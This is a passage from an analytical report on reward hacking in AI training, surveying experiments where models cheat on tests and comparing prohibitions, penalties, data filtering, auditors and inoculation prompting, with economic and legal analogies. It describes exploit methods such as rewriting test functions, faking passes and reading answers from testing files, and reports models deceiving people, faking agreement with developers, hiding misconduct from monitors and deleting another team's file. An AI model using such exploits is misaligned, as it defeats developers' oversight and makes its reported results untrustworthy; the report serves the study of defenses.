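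More recent models respond better, at least to a stern and detailed prompt. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges, each with a secret code to find. Some models searched the internet for published solutions or read the secret code from the testing system's files. A prompt that listed the forbidden behaviors and threatened automatic failure cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. Some of those four increases may be chance, because each model made only 23 attempts per prompt and one more case of cheating raises its rate by over four percentage points.

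The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the testing system. This could be displacement, but probing may just have declined less than searching. Even if every remaining case were a new kind of cheating that replaced a web search, the displacement share would be about 0.26 (8.5 ÷ 33.0).

Those models had finished training. Instructions not to cheat are harder to enforce during reinforcement learning, because the model earns a reward each time it ignores them and an exploit succeeds. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models on hard programming problems. The prompts described three ways to fool the tests, such as stopping the testing program early with a signal that everything had passed. Some prompts requested these tricks and others prohibited them. Prohibitions delayed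 and reduced cheating but did not prevent it.

This was a severe test because the models almost never solved a problem without cheating, so training had little else to reinforce. Prohibiting a trick by describing it also shows a model how to do it. When the researchers asked, one model still classified the tricks as cheating, but it described its own use of them as a way of preventing cheating.

### Penalizing cheating or discarding it

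A penalty for anything a detector recognizes as cheating is broader than a patch for one known trick, and can cover tricks nobody has listed. Developers can also discard the cheating attempts so that the model learns nothing from them.

The two methods have different effects in a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts the same problem several times. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose one of four attempts solves the problem, one cheats and two fail. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. The table shows each attempt's reward minus the average.

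| | Honest solution | Cheating | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Cheating earns 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Cheating attempt discarded | +0.67 | No effect | −0.33 |

Discarding the attempt stops training from encouraging it, while the penalty actively discourages it.

Researchers compared the two methods in a December 2025 benchmark, using Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba. The model had to solve programming problems but could also replace the function that tested its code. It almost never cheated before training, but after 200 training steps without intervention, it cheated in about 79 percent of attempts. With a perfect detector, penalties kept cheating at about zero and discarding kept it to 0.9 percent.

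Discarding may have worked slightly less well because the model sometimes replaced the test function even when its solution was correct. The researchers did not discard those attempts, so training could still reinforce the habit.

Real detectors miss some cheating, so a small penalty may not be enough. In this benchmark, a passing solution earned 3.5 points and a failed one usually earned 0.5. The penalty took away 3 points, so a detected exploit also earned 0.5. If the detector catches 90 percent of exploits, cheating earns an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5, or 0.8 points. On a problem the model can't solve, that is better than failing honestly. One training run where this happened ended in heavy cheating.

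A penalty of 4 points would lower the average to −0.1 and make cheating the worse choice. But the detector also flags some honest attempts, so a larger penalty would discourage those more too.

Across all the detectors, cheating rose above 20 percent in four runs with discarding and one with penalties. But discarding did less harm to honest performance. Models trained with it solved a share of problems about 2.3 percentage points higher than models trained with penalties and an equally accurate detector. Neither difference is very certain, because each setup had only three runs.

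A detector's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it works. An AI judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85 to 95 percent of the cheating. Penalties based on its verdicts limited cheating, although the model learned less programming. When the researchers discarded the flagged attempts instead, cheating took over in two of three runs. In one of those runs, the model's answers became much longer. The judge was worse at assessing long answers, so the model may have moved to cheating that the judge tended to miss.

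### Removing bad examples before training

Developers often train a model on examples from a stronger one before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a few of those examples contain cheating. The models played an arithmetic game where they combined given numbers to reach a target, but they could also edit the target or the test that checked the answer. The researchers checked the arithmetic separately, so their count of cheating covers every way of passing without a correct solution.

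Of about 15,600 examples collected from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2 percent contained cheating. Most of the models tested didn't learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but several did when they were trained on these examples first. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating on more than 96 percent of problems.

When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78 percent of problems honestly. No other method they tried did as well. This method requires reliably checking every example, but only once.

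With the bad examples left in, prohibitions, penalties and inoculation prompting all brought cheating below 20 percent, but their effects on honest work were very different. The stricter of two prohibitions reduced honest solutions to zero, a failure that the cheating rate alone would not reveal. The milder one left them at about 40 percent. With penalties, honest performance recovered and kept improving.

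The penalties worked even though cheating still earned between a quarter and three quarters of the full reward, because the model could learn to solve most of these problems and an honest solution earned more. In the December benchmark, the model initially solved only about a fifth of its training problems, so cheating often only had to earn more than a failed honest attempt.

Penalties also reduced cheating on programming problems that weren't part of the training. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the largest penalty cut the share that cheated from 38 to 15 percent on one set of problems and from 14 to 3 percent on another. An AI monitor judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

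### Correcting the score or checking each answer

Some models learn from a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judges. A developer who discovers an exploit can retrain the reward model to give answers that use it a low score. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared this with a broader penalty. They trained one model to find exploits and another, the auditor, to recognize them. The auditor then reduced the reward for any answer that looked like an exploit.

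On programming tasks, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B cheated in 56.9 percent of cases with neither defense and 32.3 percent after the researchers retrained the reward model. With the auditor, it solved slightly more problems but still cheated in 18.4 percent of cases. Both defenses learned from exploits found by the same model, so the auditor's advantage probably came from how it used those exploits.

### When honest work earns too little

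In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested more directly how the reward for honest work affects cheating. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on programming problems and let them rewrite the test function.

Both models tried rewriting the tests from the start, but at first their own solutions failed the new tests. After about ten training steps they tried to solve the problems honestly instead, with little success. After about 25 steps they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with commands that only printed a message. The same sequence appeared in all five repetitions with each model.

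Wu and Tang then made the problems easier. Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to cheating, but Llama, which still solved fewer of them, did. In another experiment, they limited how many correct solutions could count in each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to cheating.

This is unusually good evidence for the model at the start of this report, because the researchers changed the reward for honest work and left the exploit alone. It also suggests starting training with problems the model can solve, which doesn't depend on finding exploits. Llama's return to cheating shows the limit of that approach, since a developer eventually wants the model to attempt harder problems too.

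The researchers also tried penalties on the original, harder problems. One used an AI judge with a general instruction to look for cheating. Another used the model's internal activity. The researchers compared this activity on pairs of sentences, one about taking a shortcut and the other about doing the job properly, then reduced the reward for attempts in which it resembled the activity on the shortcut sentences. The results for Phi-4-mini are below.

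| Training | Cheated when able to | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Could rewrite tests, no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Could rewrite tests, AI judge penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Could rewrite tests, internal signal penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Could not rewrite tests | 2.5% | 15.2% |

Removing the opportunity worked best on both measures. Wu and Tang say that restricting access to the tests is usually simpler than their method. Penalties matter mainly for exploits that a developer hasn't found or can't close.

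### How cheating spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks began to misbehave elsewhere. According to Rogero, the models became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Khalifa and colleagues add that the models cooperated with malicious users and faked agreement with their developers' aims. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

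Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that individual exploits are instances of a general strategy, in which a model learns to look for places where satisfying the evaluator is easier than doing the task. If they are right, patching an exploit can leave the strategy intact.

In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI tested this idea by training models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then giving them problems with 13 other types. When asked to look for exploits, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25 percent of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5 percent.

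GPT-OSS and Qwen were about equally able to find new exploits, but GPT-OSS used them more readily. A developer who patched only the 13 known types could still expect a model like GPT-OSS to use others, while a model like Qwen would be less likely to. This is only one comparison between two models, and both learned to cheat from examples instead of discovering it through reinforcement learning.

The arithmetic game gives more evidence of a general habit. In that game, Qwen2.5-7B learned to make the test accept any answer. On ordinary programming problems it cheated differently, by writing code that returned the expected results of the visible tests. The share of its passing solutions that cheated rose from 3 percent before any of this training to 38 percent after it.

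Cheating can also spread beyond programming. Beigi and colleagues found that training a model to cheat on code raised its rate of sycophancy (giving up correct answers when a user disagrees) from 36.2 to 58.7 percent. Training a model to exploit a reward for agreeable answers raised cheating on code from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. However, the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so some of the increase may come from reinforcement learning in general. A fairer comparison would use a model trained just as long on code with no exploits available.

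Their defense also transferred between tasks, but less when the tasks had little in common. An auditor trained on sycophancy reduced cheating on code from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, while one trained on code reduced it to 19.6 percent. Transfer was much stronger between sycophancy and overlong answers. An auditor trained on overlong answers cut sycophancy from 72.4 to 42.1 percent, nearly as much as one trained on sycophancy.

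A model can also pick up an exploit from another model's work without further training. Hu and colleagues showed models passing solutions that a model that had learned to cheat wrote for other problems. After seeing three, Claude Opus 4.7 used the exploit in about 52 percent of its own solutions, and after ten, in 85 percent. GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1 percent. The exploit was hidden in a file that looked like ordinary test settings, so models may sometimes have copied it without recognizing it as an exploit. They copied a less natural-looking exploit much less often. Having models review the code let fewer exploits through, although separate reviewers also rejected some honest solutions.

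### Telling a model that cheating is allowed

*Inoculation prompting* means telling a model during training that an exploit is allowed there, so that using the exploit does not teach the model to break rules in general. The developer removes this permission when training ends.

If a model is told to write working code but fakes its test results, training rewards it for disobeying, which may strengthen a general tendency to disobey. If the model is told that any method of passing is acceptable, faking the results doesn't violate its instructions, so training reinforces less disobedience. This may be why inoculation works, but Rogero notes that the reasons are poorly understood.

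The method tries to change what the model learns from the reward. It leaves the exploit open and the reward for using it unchanged, so cheating is likely to continue during training and may increase.

In the experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, inoculation largely stopped cheating from spreading to other misconduct, but they recommend it only as one of several defenses. Inoculation worked less well in the December benchmark, which measured whether the model kept cheating once the permission was removed. Some runs ended with little cheating, but in others the model learned the exploit almost completely. The prompt that protected best against cheating also reduced honest performance the most.

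These findings are compatible because the first concerns the spread of misconduct and the second the original exploit. A model could keep faking test results without becoming deceptive in other ways. In the arithmetic game, inoculation nearly eliminated cheating after training, but it also lowered honest performance, which only partly recovered.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises a more serious doubt. It tested three defenses against the spread of misconduct: inoculation, mixing harmless examples into the training data, and training the model on good behavior afterward. With each defense, a model could do well in standard tests and still misbehave as broadly as an untreated model when the prompt contained a particular trigger.

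One possible trigger is wording that resembles the training prompts. A developer can test for triggers like that, but the experiments suggest that others are hard to predict. The defenses lowered the overall rate of misconduct, but the misconduct that remained was concentrated in situations that ordinary tests are likely to miss. Training against a monitor of a model's written reasoning has a similar weakness, since it can teach the model to hide misconduct from the monitor without ending it.

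### Combining the methods

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes how a developer can combine several of these methods. In early experiments, Xiaomi noticed that its models tended to copy published fixes for programming bugs. It turned these cases into training examples in which the model recognizes its mistake, corrects it and carries on with the actual task. Xiaomi says the examples improved the model's behavior but gives no figures for their separate effect.

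Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi removed leaked answers from the training environments, cut off access to outside solutions, and had an AI agent search for remaining exploits. The agent found many that the team hadn't seen in training. The team kept closing exploits and rerunning the agent, which found more, until the agent could no longer cheat in any environment.

This is still patching, but the team did much of it before the model could earn a reward from the exploits. The team also kept checking for new exploits during training.

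An AI grader gave zero reward to any attempt that it confirmed had used a leaked answer. Confirmed cases stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout training. Each training step had about 25,000 attempts, so there could still have been up to 500 confirmed cases per step, plus any the grader missed. Xiaomi introduced the measures together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

The grader also came closer to changing the incentive itself by comparing the passing solutions on many tasks and giving more credit to the better ones, such as those that made only the necessary changes. Xiaomi found that models trained without this comparison increasingly suppressed error messages, loosened checks and added settings that served only the tests. Models trained with it tended to write smaller and more precise changes.

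Like any measure, the grader may have exploits of its own, and it adds to the cost of training. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, and grading accounted for 12.7 percent of the computing cost, or about $330,000.

### How often current models cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of test runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives several of the other rates below.

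| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the developer alone doesn't explain the results, since the rates for Google's two models in the table differ by nearly 55 percentage points.

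We can't tell from the rates why one model cheats less than another. A low rate could come from penalties, cleaner training examples, better-protected training environments or a combination. A model might also behave well because it recognizes the test. Gray Swan measures finished models, which differ in all these ways and in general ability.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability tests. According to CyberScoop, AISI found that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and its researchers suspect that training methods explain why some models cheat more than others. The small experiments make that plausible, since changing the training examples or the penalty turned a model that almost always cheated into one that rarely did. To confirm it for the leading models, a developer would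 have to train two versions of a model that differ in only one of these methods and run both through the same tests.

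## How far evidence about firms applies to trained AI

Firms and AI models in training can both respond to a ban by switching to a similar exploit, because the ban leaves the reward unchanged. The financial cases can therefore suggest which kinds of ban are likely to fail in training. But they can't show how much cheating will shift to other exploits, because training differs from regulation in ways that could make the shift smaller or larger. Developers control much more than a regulator does, but training also tries many more behaviors than a firm can.

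### The nearest unblocked strategy

The best-known argument that patches fail on AI is about the *nearest unblocked strategy*, the permitted option most like the banned one. Suppose developers tell a powerful AI to make people happy, and it decides to give them heroin. The developers add a penalty for heroin. The AI finds another drug with nearly the same effect, and the developers have to add another penalty. The argument has three premises:

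1. The system searches for whatever its objective favors. It chose heroin only because heroin scored well.
2. The patch leaves the objective alone. Anything else that affects people in the same way will still score well, and the options most like heroin are the likeliest to do so.
3. The space of similar options is too rich to list. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer can forbid the center square and check that no other square works almost like it. Nobody can do that for every chemical.

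An exact definition of success would remove the need for patches. Chess is too complicated for anyone to list the good moves, but its rules define winning exactly, so a strong program doesn't need a list. If a weak program kept giving away its queen on the right edge of the board and was forbidden to do that, it might give the queen away on the left edge instead.

A patch can also look successful when developers test the current model, because the model may not be able to use the next exploit until it becomes more capable. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next followed this pattern, since the new routes to leaked answers appeared only late in training.

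The original article compares an optimizer that moves to the next exploit to people who expect no penalty for obeying the letter of the law. When a government outlaws a profitable strategy, people often switch to one that "barely evades the letter of the law". The cum-ex traders who moved to foreign banks did this. But the article also warns that "humans obeying the law make poor analogies for mathematical algorithms".

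The three premises explain which exploit is likely to come next, but not whether there will be one. In the model at the start of this report, the optimizer returns to honest work once every remaining exploit yields less reward, so the argument must also assume that some unlisted option still beats honest behavior. That assumption is plausible for drugs that make people happy, but less plausible for a coding agent that can no longer reach any copy of the answer.

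Similar exploits may differ greatly in value. Under the two-day deadline for reporting stock option grants, executives could still backdate grants slightly, but they gained far less from it.

The article's alternative is to list what the system may do instead of what it may not. The system can use any exploit missing from a list of bans, but leaving a harmless option off a list of permitted actions only makes it less useful. For example, developers could let a coding agent download only certain software packages instead of blocking commands that mention a code repository. The agent then couldn't use good tools that nobody had thought to approve, and an approved package could still provide an exploit, such as a finished version of the project.

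### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied that a system might learn from its patches. In his example, a cleaning robot rushes through its job and breaks a white vase. Its developers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one. They then ban breaking red vases, mauve-turquoise vases and so on. Armstrong proposes treating these bans as examples from which the robot could work out that it shouldn't break any vases.

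Even the ban on white vases requires some learning of this kind, because the robot has to recognize a white vase in any room or light. Armstrong hopes that systems could go much further and infer from bans on quite different things that they shouldn't imprison small children. He leaves open whether any set of patches is rich enough to teach this, and whether the system might learn to manipulate people instead.

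One reason a learner can infer the wrong rule is that it often learns the simplest rule that fits its examples. This helps with vases, because "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors. But if a person rewards the robot by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be simpler than any description of a clean house, and it fits the robot's experience just as well.

Developers can also patch only the misconduct they notice. A robot penalized ten times for breaking vases could learn not to break them, or not to break them where someone will find the pieces, because both rules fit all ten examples.

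In reinforcement learning, the model also learns from unpatched exploits. Suppose the robot breaks 100 vases during training. It gets a penalty for breaking the 20 white ones and full reward for finishing quickly after breaking the other 80. Training then provides four times as much evidence against the general rule "don't break vases" as for it. This may partly explain why penalties worked better in the earlier experiments when the detector missed few exploits.

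In those experiments, both the effect of penalties and the habit of cheating carried over to new tasks. The outcome described in Armstrong's reply can therefore happen, and developers can make it more likely by catching most of the misconduct, not just its most obvious form.

### Effort moves to what is measured

A reward can defeat its purpose even if nobody cheats. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who divide their time between tasks that an employer can measure and tasks that it can't. One of its examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking. Some might also cheat, like a South Carolina teacher who gave her students the answers to a statewide test in 1989.

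If the tests measure basic skills perfectly, and teachers do some creative teaching without a bonus, the best bonus for an extra hour of basic skills is:

bonus = value of that hour − creative hours lost × value of a creative hour

Suppose an extra hour of basic skills is worth $50 to the school and an hour of creative teaching is worth $60. If each extra hour of basic skills takes half an hour from creative teaching, the best bonus is 50 − 0.5 × 60, or $20. If each extra hour takes a full hour, the formula gives −$10, so a bonus would do harm and the school should pay a fixed salary. Inaccurate tests reduce the best bonus further, because they make teachers' pay depend partly on luck.

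*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this reasoning to AI. Designers can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly more easily than for cooperating with other drivers, so they may get better driving if they weaken the reward for speed. Similarly, a coding agent's tests can check whether code works more easily than whether other programmers can maintain it.

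Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also supports some bans. An employer can encourage a task by paying for it or by prohibiting the activities that compete with it. When performance is hard to measure, pay works poorly and the employer should rely more on prohibitions. This could explain why a salesperson on commission often has more freedom during working hours than an official on a fixed salary. By the same reasoning, AI developers may need bans most where they can't measure good work well enough to reward it.

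In their model, banning one distraction causes no displacement. Suppose a salesperson earns $20 an hour in commission. She spends an hour a day on personal calls and half an hour shopping online, and stops each when more of it would be worth less to her than the commission. If her employer bans calls, more shopping is still worth less than the commission, so she spends the freed hour selling.

This result assumes that the value of shopping doesn't change when she can't make calls. Texting does become more valuable when she can't call, because it serves the same purpose, so she does more of it. The nearest unblocked strategy is a substitute in the same way, and the displacement share depends on how close a substitute it is. LIBOR and currency rigging were poor substitutes for each other because different traders profited from them.

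The model also assumes that the employer knows every possible distraction and can ban any of them. The nearest unblocked strategy argument is based on the opposite assumption. The case for bans is therefore strongest where the list of alternatives is short, as with the files an agent can open in a sealed environment.

### When a reward can't be exploited

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when a developer can find a reward that leaves nothing to exploit. They compare the true reward (what the designers want) with a proxy (the reward the designers use). A proxy is *hackable* if there are two ways of behaving that it ranks in the opposite order from the true reward.

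In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. The owner considers two simpler rewards.

| Rooms the robot cleans | True reward | Reward for attic and bedroom only | Reward for attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The attic-only reward is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two cleaned. The reward for two rooms gives these options equal scores. Leaving the kitchen out of that reward is safe because it never reverses the owner's ranking for any combination of rooms.

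That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so with a probability of 10 percent, averages 0.1 under both the two-room reward and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 under the two-room reward and 1 under the true reward. The two-room proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, even though it does almost nothing.

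Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If a system can freely vary the probabilities of its actions, even within a small range, an unhackable proxy must either rank all behavior exactly as the true reward does or score all behavior the same. This result still holds when considering only behavior that scores near the top of the proxy, and it usually holds after one exploit is banned, because the ban leaves a range of other behavior available.

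If the system can choose only from a finite list of behaviors, however, some useful unhackable proxy almost always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a minor condition missing from the original theorem. The theorem gives some theoretical support for listing what a system may do, although developers still have to find such a proxy. The 2026 paper also studies systems that plan using an imperfect model of the world. If the range of behavior is wide enough, such models almost always rank some behaviors in the wrong order, and a finite list doesn't guarantee a safe alternative for them.

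These results are less alarming than they may seem, because a hackable proxy could reward worse behavior, but training won't necessarily find that behavior. The definition also includes harmless reversals. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if the robot could solve climate change instead of washing dishes, though nobody expects it to discover how.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under it, a proxy that roughly tracks the true reward is hackable only if the behavior that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than some existing behavior. Suppose the robot used to clean each room half the time, for an average true reward of 1.5. If the two-room reward makes it clean the attic and bedroom every time, the true reward rises to 2, so this proxy is not hackable relative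 to the robot's old behavior, even though it is imperfect.

The same logic applies to a sales target or any other imperfect measure, so the theorem is a reason to expect exploits in both firms and AI, but not to expect more displacement in one than in the other.

### Precise rules and broad standards

A ban doesn't have to name a particular exploit. It can be a precise rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, or a broad standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. The difference, according to Kaplow (1992) in *Rules Versus Standards*, is that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard required afterward.

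Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more each time someone interprets or applies them. Rules therefore suit conduct that happens often. If a rule costs $1 million more to write than a standard but saves $100 per case, it recovers the extra cost after 10,000 cases. Training involves huge numbers of similar attempts, so by this reasoning developers should prefer rules.

People adapt to rules. A tax rule that misses one transaction in a thousand does little harm until taxpayers learn which one it misses and start using it all the time. The US Treasury introduced a general anti-abuse regulation in the 1990s partly because taxpayers kept finding ways around the wording of specific rules. Under a standard, a firm can instead exaggerate its costs to argue that a precaution would have been unreasonable, because it usually knows those costs better than a court does.

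AI developers face a similar choice. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, favors "good values and judgment over strict rules", partly because rules may not cover every situation. The previous version listed separate principles, but Anthropic now explains its reasons so that models can apply them to new cases. It acknowledges that specific rules can make a model more predictable. Armstrong wanted a system to infer the general rule from its patches, whereas Anthropic tries to state it directly. Either way, a model may not follow the rule if training rewards breaking it.

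People often follow broad standards that nobody has written down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that contracts can't cover every situation, because the people who draft them can't think of everything, extra detail costs money, and courts can't verify some facts. They argue that AI rewards are incomplete for much the same reasons.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker who earns a fee for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would feel bad about breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. They conclude that AI systems will have to predict which actions a community would consider wrong and count that against taking them.

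Since 2018, language models have become much better at this prediction. But one model in the earlier experiments correctly classified a trick as cheating and used it anyway, so knowing a norm isn't enough to make a model follow it. The same is true of firms, as the currency rigging during the LIBOR investigations showed.

### Differences between regulation and training

Five differences affect how readily misconduct moves.

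| Difference | Displacement in training, compared with firms |
|---|---|
| A penalty changes a firm's costs but a model's dispositions | Less likely if developers catch most cheating, more likely if they don't |
| Firms can read the rules in advance | Less likely at first |
| Training makes far more attempts | More likely |
| Developers can rerun training and control the whole reward | Less likely |
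| A model can practice against the judge of a broad standard | More likely |

For a firm, a fine works like a price. If a bank can gain $1 million from a scheme and has a 10 percent chance of paying a $5 million fine, it still gains $500,000 on average. Raising the fine to $20 million makes the scheme unprofitable, but the bank wants profit as much as before, so it has the same reason to look for another scheme.

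A penalty in training, like a penalty on a firm, makes an exploit less rewarding, but it also changes the model's habits, which remain when training ends. The model may learn not to cheat, and then ignore an exploit even where using it would be rewarded, or it may learn only to avoid the detector, and then cheat wherever it expects no detector. This difference from firms is only partial, because employees also pick up habits at work, as Wells Fargo's staff did when they changed branches.

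Firms can often prepare for a rule before it takes effect. The SEC adopted its changes to executives' trading plans about two months ahead, which gave executives time to plan sales for just after the 90-day wait. A model usually encounters a new penalty only by triggering it, so it can't plan to stay just within the rule from the start. Firms have less of an advantage when the prompt describes the ban or when the model recognizes the kind of test it is in. Advance notice also lets a cautious firm stop before it breaks a new rule, whereas a model has to cheat before the penalty can change its behavior.

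The number of attempts matters most for rare exploits. Suppose a random attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of finding a particular exploit. If 100 traders at a bank each try one new idea a week, they make 5,200 attempts a year and take about 19 years on average to find it. Xiaomi's training made about 25,000 attempts per step, so it would take about four steps on average. Neither traders nor models search purely at random, but the difference in scale is large. Training also reinforces the exploit as soon as it earns a reward, whereas a trader may keep it secret.

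The displacement share should be much easier to measure in AI than in finance. A developer can go back to an earlier copy of a model, close an exploit, train again, and compare how often each kind of cheating occurs with and without the fix. Most of the financial cases lacked a comparison group like this, and a regulator can't create one by repeating 2012 without the new rule.

Developers also set the entire reward. Bank regulators could fine Wells Fargo, but the bank set its own sales targets. An AI developer controls both the penalties and the targets, and can also make honest work earn more reward by starting with problems that the model can solve.

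Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a more ambitious change based on an idea from economics. If an owner can't specify everything a manager should do, the owner can sometimes sell the firm to the manager, who then has a reason to care about all of its profits. Similarly, an AI system that labels photos on a social network could receive a reward that also reflects the size of the network, advertising revenue and bad publicity. Labels that offend people would then lower the system's reward even if nobody had thought to ban them. But these results depend on much more than the labels, so it would be hard to tell which labels had helped. The system might also find exploits in the broader reward.

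Rerunning training whenever a detector catches cheating also risks selecting for cheating that the detector misses. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, of which 16 cheat openly, two are honest and two cheat in ways that the detector misses. If the developer rejects every version that the detector catches, four remain, and the share that cheat undetected rises from a tenth to half.

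A judge applying a broad standard is easier to exploit in training than in court. A firm may appear before a particular judge only once, and that judge can ask for new evidence, whereas a model can receive thousands of scores from the same automated judge in a single training step. If the automated judge tends to miss cheating in long answers, training will reward long answers that cheat, as may have happened in one of the earlier experiments.

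A developer can reduce this risk by having people or a separate AI judge review samples of the model's work without using their verdicts as rewards. Training then wouldn't directly reward the model for fooling these reviewers, although a trick that fools one judge may also fool another.
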